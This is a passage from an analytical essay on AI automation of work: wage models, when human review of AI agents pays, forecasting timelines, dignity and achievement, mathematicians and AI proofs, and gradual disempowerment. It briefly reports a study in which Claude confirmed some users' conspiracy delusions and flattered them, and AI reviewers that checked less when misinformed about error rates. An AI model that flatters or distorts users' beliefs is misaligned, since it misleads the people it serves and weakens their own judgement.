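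Wages don't fall to zero in this model, and in total they are higher than they were before AI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would not accept less in the wider economy. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land, energy or other scarce resources, though he thinks the damage would be limited. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), adds that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could lose from the remaining automation even if they gain from automation overall.

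*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows both outcomes in one model, which ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that AI can do more complex ones over time. If complexity has no upper limit, and enough of the work is extremely complex, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, describes a baseline in which full automation takes 20 years and wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

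Whether people keep their place depends on whether some essential task will always remain that machines can't do more cheaply than people. If tasks are complements, such a task would be extremely valuable, but complementarity doesn't guarantee that one will remain. Restrepo's result holds even if every task is essential, and in his model, as in Jones and Tonetti's, a person or a machine can do any given task. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) likewise find in *Data-Driven Automation* that automation can become complete even when tasks are complements.

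Complete automation could take a very long time. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more slowly. It might be, for example, 10% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. Thompson and colleagues point out that technically possible automation may also cost too much. They cite a study which found that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Some work may also need a human by definition, as sport does, because people want to watch other people struggle and win.

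The evidence so far doesn't settle whether people will keep the task of supervising AI. People still seem better at choosing research problems, but AI has overtaken experts at choosing experiments, which also seemed to depend on judgement. A client might insist on a human supervisor, even one who no longer improves the work, to have someone to blame.

### When checking pays

For a single company the question is simpler. Review pays if

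error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 5% of its tasks, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs the company $1,000. Review is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $30 per task. If it costs $20, the company should keep it.

Suppose a better agent makes errors in only 1% of tasks. The remaining errors are harder to spot, and the reviewer pays less attention because almost everything is right, so the share caught falls to 40%. Review is now worth $4 and still costs $20. A sensible manager would stop the reviews, even though they still catch some errors.

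The company may then trust the agent with more important work. At the new rates, review is worth paying for again once an error costs more than $5,000. But larger tasks usually take longer to check, and they give the agent more chances to make mistakes. The table shows how these effects can make review more or less worthwhile.

| Task | Error rate | Share caught | Loss per error | Review is worth | Review costs |
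|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent, ordinary task | 5% | 60% | $1,000 | $30 | $20 |
| Better agent, same task | 1% | 40% | $1,000 | $4 | $20 |
| Better agent, higher stakes, no harder to check | 1% | 40% | $10,000 | $40 | $20 |
| Better agent, higher stakes, ten times as long to check | 1% | 40% | $10,000 | $40 | $200 |
| Ten such steps joined, any error spoils the whole | 9.6% | 40% | $10,000 | $382 | $200 |

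In the last row, the agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, so it makes at least one error in 9.6% of projects. Review pays for itself again because the agent is doing more, although it is no worse at any single step. If the agent then improved to 99.9% per step, review would be worth about $40 and the company would again do better without it. Supervision could therefore disappear and return several times, as agents master one size of task and companies then give them a larger one. It would last as long as companies kept finding larger tasks that agents did unreliably.

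These figures count only the losses that the company bears. If an error costs $10,000 but the public bears $9,000 of that, review in the third row is worth $44,000 less per thousand tasks to the company than...

Better tools can reduce how much people have to review. *The Checking Problem* (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output people had to check to keep errors within a set limit. With a plain tool they had to check everything, because they couldn't tell which answers were doubtful. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they could safely skip about half. Having the tool verify its own work reduced the share they had to check only slightly further, to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and was the only arrangement that exceeded the error limit.

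A company also has to know its AI's error rate before it can safely stop checking the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests requiring a number of error-free audits equal to three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. If a $20 review catches 40% of errors and each error costs $1,000, the highest acceptable rate is 5%, so 60 error-free audits are enough. If each error costs $100,000, the rate falls to 0.05% and the company needs 6,000. A company that switches to a new model every few months might never complete enough audits of any one model.

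Replacing the human reviewer with an AI one doesn't avoid this problem. *Counting the Bandages* also describes a small experiment in which AI reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained errors. The reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews when their instructions gave the true error rate, but in only 11 of 40 when the instructions put it at 3%. The false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later work.

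### Decades or a year

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades because organisations adapt slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to raise productivity noticeably. Factory owners at first replaced steam engines with electric power and gained little. They gained much more when they rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan said in July 2026 that this kind of adaptation had not really started, even in software.

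The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to replace people much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters urgently want one.

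Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. But METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If it were 1.3 times as fast, similar reasoning would imply that AI alone had made progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

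The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one forecaster's date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly. The sharp move to 2027 came three months later. Even the most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up the forecasters now infer.

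Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence surprises them, but these revisions also show how little the models constrain the answer. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Either pace is much closer to their scenario than to a world in which little changes for decades.

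The two timescales also concern different events, since an AI that can do all white-collar work might exist for years before most companies reorganise around it. The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI companies, which build the models, use them at once and need few outside permissions. Full automation could therefore reach AI research long before it reached hospitals. Narayanan doubts that this would quickly put everyone else out of work, since medical trials and company reorganisations would still take time. But AI that could do every manager's job might also speed up reorganisation, and new companies could organise around AI from the start.

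### What each side should expect by 2028

| What to watch | If supervision lasts | If full automation is close |
|---|---|---|
| Research at AI companies | They still compete to hire human researchers | At least one would rather lose its human researchers than its AI |
| Anthropic's fully autonomous research and development, none in August 2026 | Still a very small share | A substantial and growing share |
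| Google DeepMind's code changes that need a person, about 88% in October 2026 | A slow decline | A fall to well under half |
| Companies that stop routine review of high-stakes work | Expensive failures, after which they bring people back | No more failures than their competitors, and lower costs |
| Jobs in specifying, testing and auditing AI | Growth across many industries | Little growth, even as AI does much more work |

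If the AI Futures Project is right, the first three rows should change soonest. If they haven't changed by 2028, that would be strong evidence against its forecast, unless governments or companies had deliberately slowed down. It would be much weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues, who give no date. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept rapid change inside AI companies, but they would have trouble explaining how ordinary companies could let general-purpose agents do high-stakes work unsupervised and still prosper.

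Wages will be a poor guide to whether supervision will last. Rising pay for the people who supervise AI would be consistent with their work remaining essential, but also with the O-ring model just before a company automates the last task, and with the early years of Korinek and Suh's baseline. A better test would be to find jobs in which AI has become able to do the last human task, and see whether employers still pay someone to do it.

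## What do people lose in dignity and agency?

An employer can keep paying people to supervise AI while taking away much of what made the job worth doing. Supervisors may no longer use their skills or deserve much credit for the result, but may still be blamed when something goes wrong. Full automation would end those problems but create others, because nobody would need people's abilities. Whether a comfortable income could make up for that depends on what dignity requires and on how well people live without jobs.

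### Skill, credit and blame under supervision

People can enjoy using a skill regardless of what it earns or produces. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called this the Aristotelian Principle. He held that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy using complex ones more. The bored pilot whom Zuboff described had probably kept most of his skills, but on a good flight he had no need to use them. Pilots lose this enjoyment before they lose their skills, and monthly simulator sessions don't restore it to their working flights, which they still spend watching screens.

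Automation can also make it harder to say who deserves credit for a result. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion of the board game Go, four games to one. He retired three years later, saying that even as the best human player he would not be at the top. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) use his story to introduce the achievement gap, which opens when work turns out well but no person deserves much praise for it. They also see this problem in ordinary workplaces.

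Danaher and Nyholm measure an achievement by four things:

- the value of what the person produced
- how much the person contributed to it, as opposed to luck
- what it cost them in effort, time, attention and stress
- how voluntarily they did it

When a lawyer has an AI agent search several thousand contracts, the resulting report may be more valuable than one the lawyer wrote alone, because the agent overlooks less. But a lawyer who accepts the report's four hundred entries in an afternoon has contributed little and made little effort. A lawyer who notices a missed exception and corrects it has achieved something, though less than one who found every clause by hand.

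It also matters who plans the work. Danaher and Nyholm contrast engineers who design a car for machines to build with workers who build a car that an algorithm designed. Both groups still have jobs, but the second has handed over the creative part. Scientists could end up like the second group, because AI already chooses experiments more efficiently than experts on some tasks. A biologist might spend years skilfully carrying out experiments that a model selected.

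We can't conclude from this that automation reduces achievement overall. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) separates the weak claim that automation creates some achievement gaps, which is easy to accept, from the strong claim that people lose more opportunities for achievement than they gain. To establish the strong claim, we would also have to count new achievements, such as those of the Microsoft developers who took on work that had been beyond them. Even then, the theory doesn't specify how much each of its four conditions counts. A programmer who builds a useful app in a day with an agent's help has produced something more valuable with less effort, and we can't tell from the theory whether that is a greater or smaller achievement.

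In his reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Daniel Tigard accepts that automation threatens people's achievements but disputes that this opens a "gap". The disagreement is mainly about concepts, and a worker who feels that nothing they did made a difference has the same complaint whether or not we call it a gap.

Supervisors can still be blamed for accidents when they no longer get credit for the work. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, but that this protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator gets the blame because they were closest to the accident, even if they had little control over it.

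In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

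Vasquez did neglect her job, so she was partly to blame. But US accident investigators criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Research on vigilance suggests that few people could have done the job well for a whole shift. A clearer example of a moral crumple zone would be a reviewer who has one minute to check each of an agent's changes, misses a fault that takes an hour to find, and is fired for it.

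When people do the work themselves, they usually get both the credit and the blame for it. Someone who supervises an AI doing that work can get most of the blame but only a little of the credit.

### When nobody needs the work

When full automation leaves people no part in the work, they can no longer serve as its "crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over. But they also lose the chance to contribute, recognition for contributing, and the standing that comes from being needed.

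A restaurant cook has all three. The cook feeds people, hears their thanks, and knows that the restaurant will have to close if the cook falls ill. If machines could cook just as well for almost nothing, the cook could still make dinner for friends, who might enjoy it more because a friend made it. The cook would still contribute something and be recognized for it, but nobody would depend on the cook for food.

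People would still need each other in close relationships. A child wants a particular parent, and a friend can't send a machine to a funeral in their place. So the people with the most to lose are probably those who have few close relationships and get their standing mainly from strangers, such as patients, customers or readers of their research. Being needed also gives people bargaining power, which they could lose even if they were happy.

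People who no longer work could have more agency in private life but very little in public life. Someone with an income and no job can pursue aims that work used to crowd out, such as learning an instrument or looking after a parent. But what they do would seldom affect what happens outside their own circle.

### What dignity requires

If dignity is a status that every person has, people keep it whether or not machines do their work. In the classic argument for this view, Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity has no equivalent. A company may be able to replace someone as a worker, but that person still has no equivalent in Kant's sense. On this account, a well-paid but idle population would keep all of its dignity, though it might lose other things.

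This account has the advantage of treating babies, retired people and people too ill to work as everyone's equals. But it offers little guidance about automation, because people keep this kind of dignity even in slavery. We also need to know what respecting their status involves.

On one view, respecting people means treating them as agents who can understand reasons and make their own choices. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a government insults people's dignity as responsible agents when it judges them by secret or retroactive rules, because they can't use such rules to decide what to do. Income alone wouldn't satisfy this account. People without work would have dignity in Fuller's sense if institutions explained their decisions, let people challenge them and left people free to run their own lives, but not if machines looked after everyone well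 without ever consulting them. A supervisor whose approval doesn't affect the result has a similar complaint, even on a high salary.

Others think society owes people the chance to contribute. In *How to Make Opportunity Equal* (2007), the philosopher Paul Gomberg argued that justice concerns what people can do for others as well as what they receive. If an economy has only a few interesting jobs, even a fair competition will leave most people with routine ones, so he proposed that everyone share both routine and complex work. Michael Sandel argued in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that people want esteem for producing what others need and value, so compensating them as consumers doesn't make up for losing their role as producers.

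According to Gomberg and Sandel, a well-paid but idle population would lack something that more money can't provide. Gomberg could welcome machines that took over only the routine work, provided people shared the rest. Full automation is a harder case for their view. If machines do everything better, a government could still create jobs for people, but the people in those jobs would probably know that nobody needed them. Society can't owe people a chance to be useful if it has no use for them, unless it deliberately reserves some work for people.

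Catholic social teaching holds that dignity is a status and that work is part of a person's good. Its most recent major document on AI is *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. According to the Vatican, he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical that founded modern Catholic teaching on labour. Crux, a Catholic news outlet, reports that Leo insists on the dignity of all persons and warns against treating them, for the sake of efficiency, as means to an end or as something to improve.

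The claim about work comes from earlier documents. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II taught that work exists for the person and that people become more fully human through it. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI, says technology should not increasingly replace human work, because this would harm humanity. On this view, people who no longer worked would keep their full dignity but miss part of a good life.

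This view holds up better under full automation than Gomberg's or Sandel's, because it places much of the value of work in its effect on the worker. John Paul II also defined work broadly enough to include unpaid activity, so growing vegetables that nobody needs might count. But Catholic teaching also values work as a way to support a family and serve the community, and growing unneeded vegetables does little of either.

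### Mathematicians after the machines' proofs

Mathematics is the first profession in which many leading experts have had to ask these questions about their own work. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the field's most famous problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He expects to lose his standing as someone whose proofs are needed, though he can still prove theorems and his university still employs him.

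Three days after the announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies were harming the field by pushing to solve problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a person who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solutions to famous problems were therefore a good sign that understanding had grown. An AI company can now produce the solution without the rest of this process.

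A computer can verify a proof that people are far from understanding. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The announcement was four pages long, and the formal proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish. The computer's check establishes that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't show which ideas in the proof are worth learning.

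When the medallists stressed the importance of understanding, they were defending a view that mathematicians held before machines overtook them at proofs. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding.

But many mathematicians don't share that view. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the statement but refused to sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who want to understand in order to solve problems. Gowers worries that the statement's message to problem-solvers, including himself, is that they have the wrong temperament.

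Gowers's objection makes the loss look worse. Mathematicians who want understanding can keep pursuing it with AI's help, but those who mainly wanted to be the first to solve a problem have lost their goal. Something similar happened to Gowers's own research. His group in Cambridge was studying how people prove interesting theorems in order to make computers do it too. Language models succeeded without insights from such study, which removed one of the main reasons for the project.

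Other mathematicians think the profession can adapt. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI's results as they have interpreted each other's. András Juhász of Oxford argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that we should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

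Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" built on being first to publish, and to value judgement, vision and communication instead. They also want universities to give less weight to papers in hiring and more to talks, discussion and mentoring. Mathematicians could then synthesise AI's results, repair the existing literature and explain it all to other people.

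This would give mathematicians something new to contribute, at least for a while. But an AI that can find a proof may also learn to explain it better than a professor can. It still can't understand the proof for someone else. If human understanding is valuable in itself, people will always have a part in producing it, though perhaps more as students than as teachers.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects something similar to happen in his own field. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), he admits that he finds the prospect disturbing, because much of his personal status depends on a way of thinking that AI may make unnecessary. He still expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics. A profession's loss of standing matters, but so do the benefits to everyone else, and it would be hard to justify withholding a useful discovery so that an expert could have the satisfaction of making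 it.

### Who signs the proof?

Mathematicians also disagree about who deserves credit for AI's results. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Tao and the other medallists say that companies often rush to announce solutions without properly citing the earlier work those solutions depend on.

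Readers use the author's name on a paper to know whom to praise and who will answer for mistakes. AI separates the two. A mathematician who signs an AI-generated proof alone may get credit for an achievement that is barely theirs and be held responsible for errors they could not have found. Naming Claude as an author describes the contribution more accurately, but Claude can't lose a job or a reputation if the paper is found to contain plagiarism. A company can answer for mistakes, though its name doesn't show what any particular person did.

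Detailed disclosure of AI use would help readers even if mathematicians never agree on who counts as an author. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require it. He opens the essay with his own disclosure, which lists the tasks for which he used an OpenAI model, such as finding examples and helping with the bibliography, and says that he wrote all of the text himself. Readers can then judge his achievement, provided he is telling the truth, but journals would have trouble checking whether such disclosures are accurate.

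### Letting a chatbot decide

Mathematicians did not choose to have machines overtake them, but people can also give up agency willingly, by letting AI decide what to believe or do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often conversations with Claude create this risk. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate
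2. their value judgements are not authentically their own
3. their actions do not fit their values

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about wildlife, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their opinion. Any of these would disempower them, though losing a skill would not necessarily. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation are no less empowered.

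The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. A separate check looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them.

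Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort users' beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed people's delusions that they were victims of a conspiracy. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Users showed signs of having actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of having taken distorted actions in 0.018%.

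About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send its messages unchanged. Some who sent AI-written messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This could be because flattery is pleasant, or because many people want someone else to decide for them. Either way, a company that trained its models mainly to please users could make the problem worse. The share of rated conversations with this potential also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether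 Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

These percentages are rough. Claude's ratings were within one step of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but one step on the four-step scale can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe". When a category is this rare, a few false positives can inflate its percentage. But the count of actual harm is probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it. The study covers one company's product in a single week, and two of its four authors worked for that company.

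At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 severe cases daily. The result also matters for people without jobs, who have more of their time to plan for themselves. If they let a chatbot plan it, they give up the freedom that was supposed to make up for losing the job.

### The case for a life without work

Many people don't enjoy their work, though essays about its dignity mostly come from academics and popes, whose own work is unusually interesting. For *Are You Happy While You Work?* (2017), Alex Bryson and George MacKerron used a phone app to ask people in Britain at random moments what they were doing and how they felt. In more than a million responses, people were less happy doing paid work than any of 39 other activities except being ill in bed.

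John Danaher, who co-wrote the paper on achievement gaps, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse. In his view, employers have too much power over workers' lives, income is insecure and unequal, and work takes over people's free time. Individuals can't solve these problems by changing jobs, because the problems come from how labour markets work. He concludes that we should welcome the automation of work and find achievement elsewhere.

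In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept a less efficient method because it makes golf possible. A machine that does the job more efficiently therefore doesn't threaten the game, just as cars haven't ruined running races. Suits argued that in a utopia where machines provided everything, people would spend their lives playing games, and that this would be the ideal existence.

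Winning a difficult game can satisfy most of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions for achievement. It takes effort, the player causes the result, and playing is voluntary. The result may have no value to anyone else, but Danaher and Nyholm accept that Lee Sedol's titles were achievements. Lee stopped playing professionally once a machine could beat him, which suggests that games don't console everyone. But many other professionals still play Go, and people still play chess decades after computers became better at it.

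Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a harder case, in which technology makes many leisure activities unnecessary too. A pill could keep people fit without exercise, and robots might be better at raising children. Bostrom argues that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they value for their own sake. They could also give each other purposes. If your friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, no machine can provide it. Traditions can also give people purposes, since a robot can't honour your grandmother on your behalf.

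Wanting to be needed is also somewhat perverse. Doctors are needed because people fall ill, but a good doctor would be delighted if a vaccine put them out of work. If being needed were valuable enough to justify keeping the need, we would have a reason to keep some diseases. Those who worry about losing the standing that comes from being needed have to explain why mathematics or law is different. They could reply that they want people to keep the activity rather than the problem, but this would bring them much closer to Suits.

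Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits raises a difficulty with his own utopia. Some of its inhabitants can't bear to think of their lives as games, so they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they ban the computers. Suits leaves open whether people could be satisfied with challenges they know are unnecessary.

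Mathematicians may soon find out what people lose when AI can do their work. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, some of those at the field's 2026 world congress argued that AI doesn't change why people might want to do mathematics. The childhood of the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives that argument some support. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with a case that, unknown to him, Leonhard Euler had proved two centuries earlier. He failed, but he discovered patterns in the differences between powers that later helped him understand polynomials. He got a lot out of work that nobody needed, but he was also dreaming of solving a famous open problem. We can't know whether he would have spent those happy hours on it if a free program could have given him the proof.

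### How people live without jobs

Evidence about unemployment is the least encouraging. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929–30, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers had far more time to read but borrowed only about half as many library books. Many men lost track of how they spent their days. In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined the results of more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of people with jobs. In studies that followed people over time, their mental health got worse when they lost a job and improved when they found another, so the difference isn't just due to unhappy people being more likely to lose their jobs.

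But unemployed people usually lose income as well, and Marienthal's families were desperately poor. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work and money in a field experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They offered some of the refugees paid work and gave others a similar amount of cash without work. The work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of those with work were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is the best evidence here that an income can't fully replace a job. However, the refugees had little else to do in the camp, and a rich, automated society could offer people much more.

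Shame explains some of the harm too. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more people around them were also unemployed. In Germany, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although little about their daily lives had changed. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one. If nobody had a job, this kind of shame might largely disappear.

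Retirement generally seems to do much less harm than unemployment. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found that Germans who retired voluntarily were about as satisfied with life as before, because being happier with their leisure offset being less happy with their income. Those who were forced to retire did worse. But retired people can look back on decades of contribution and often chose when to stop, so a 25-year-old whom no employer had ever needed might feel very different.

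Lottery winners mostly keep their jobs, even when they have the money to quit. Among Swedish winners, David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that annual earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $1 million would earn roughly $10,000 less per year. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade, with smaller effects on their happiness and mental health. These results show that money makes people more satisfied, and perhaps that people like having the option to quit. Few of the winners stopped working, so we can't learn much from these studies about how idleness affects people.

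| Group | Do they have enough money? | Did they choose to stop working? | Do most adults around them work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Often not | Usually not | Usually |
| Retired people | Often | Often | Yes, but not most people their age |
| Lottery winners | Yes | Most did not stop | Yes |
| A well-paid population after full automation | Yes | Mostly not | No |

Judging from the lives of unemployed people probably makes life after full automation look too bleak, since many of them are short of money and ashamed of having no job. Retired people and lottery winners are probably too encouraging a comparison, because they live among people who still work and most of them have been needed at some point. Children who grew up after full automation would never have had that experience. They might not miss it, or they might find it harder than their grandparents did to believe that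 anything they did mattered.

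## How could the loss of work become a loss of power?

A population that lived well without jobs would depend on somebody continuing to pay for it. Today people can insist on payment, because employers need their labour and governments need their taxes. If AI did the work, people would have to rely on what they owned, on their votes, or on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that none of these would be secure. They presented a version of the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as for AI, so a market or a government is aligned to the extent that it does what people want. Their argument, the gradual disempowerment thesis, consists of six claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

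| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this | Good: people live longer and are richer than in the past, despite wars and atrocities |
| 2. This happens partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people | Good historical evidence, with important exceptions |
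| 3. If these systems need people less, they will serve people less well | Indirect and disputed, mostly from oil-rich states |
| 4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will produce more of them | Small examples, such as addictive online content |
| 5. When one system stops serving people, it can make the others worse | Many examples of harm spreading, but none of an unstoppable spiral |
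| 6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes | Conjecture |

### Why institutions serve people at all

Most people in rich countries can easily buy a coffee, although nobody has ordered farmers, shippers and baristas to provide it. The suppliers want the customer's money, and the customer has money mainly because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show that people can influence the economy explicitly, by boycotting a café or going on strike, but also do so implicitly, because they earn and spend most of the money and companies have to make what people will buy.

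States depend on people in both ways too. Voters can remove a government, and even a dictator needs people to collect taxes and guard the palace. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than elections. They say it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The effects of losing it are hard to test for the same reason.

Historically, being needed has not been enough to give people power. Plantation owners depended on slaves but used violence to stop them from withholding their labour. After the Black Death, workers were scarce across much of Europe. Peasants in England gradually became freer, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom. People seem to gain influence from being needed only if they can also refuse to work, leave or organise.

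Despite this objection, a weaker form of the thesis still holds. A plantation owner had to keep enough workers alive to bring in the harvest, which is a terribly low minimum. An owner with machines for every task would not have to keep any workers alive.

### How wages can hold steady while workers lose influence

In the United States, workers' pay has been around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could break this pattern by becoming better than people at nearly all mental work. In Restrepo's economic model, workers' share of income also falls towards zero once computers can do every essential task. But this fall is still a forecast, and workers' share has stayed steady through a century of automation.

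Kulveit and colleagues describe two incentives, besides the competitive pressure to drop supervisors, that could speed the change. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over. If students avoid translation because they think the job will disappear, fewer good translators will be left to compete with AI.

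Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60% of them. AI then raises output to 1,000, while their share falls to 6%. Workers still earn 60 units and, if prices stay the same, can buy everything they bought before. The drop in their share is relative disempowerment. It matters most when people compete for something scarce, such as land near a city or a politician's attention, because everyone else combined used to have less money than workers and now has nearly sixteen times as much.

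Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet their basic needs. For this to happen in the example, something else has to go wrong, such as a large rise in the price of necessities:

| | Before AI | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of necessities | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Left after necessities | 30 | 30 | −30 |

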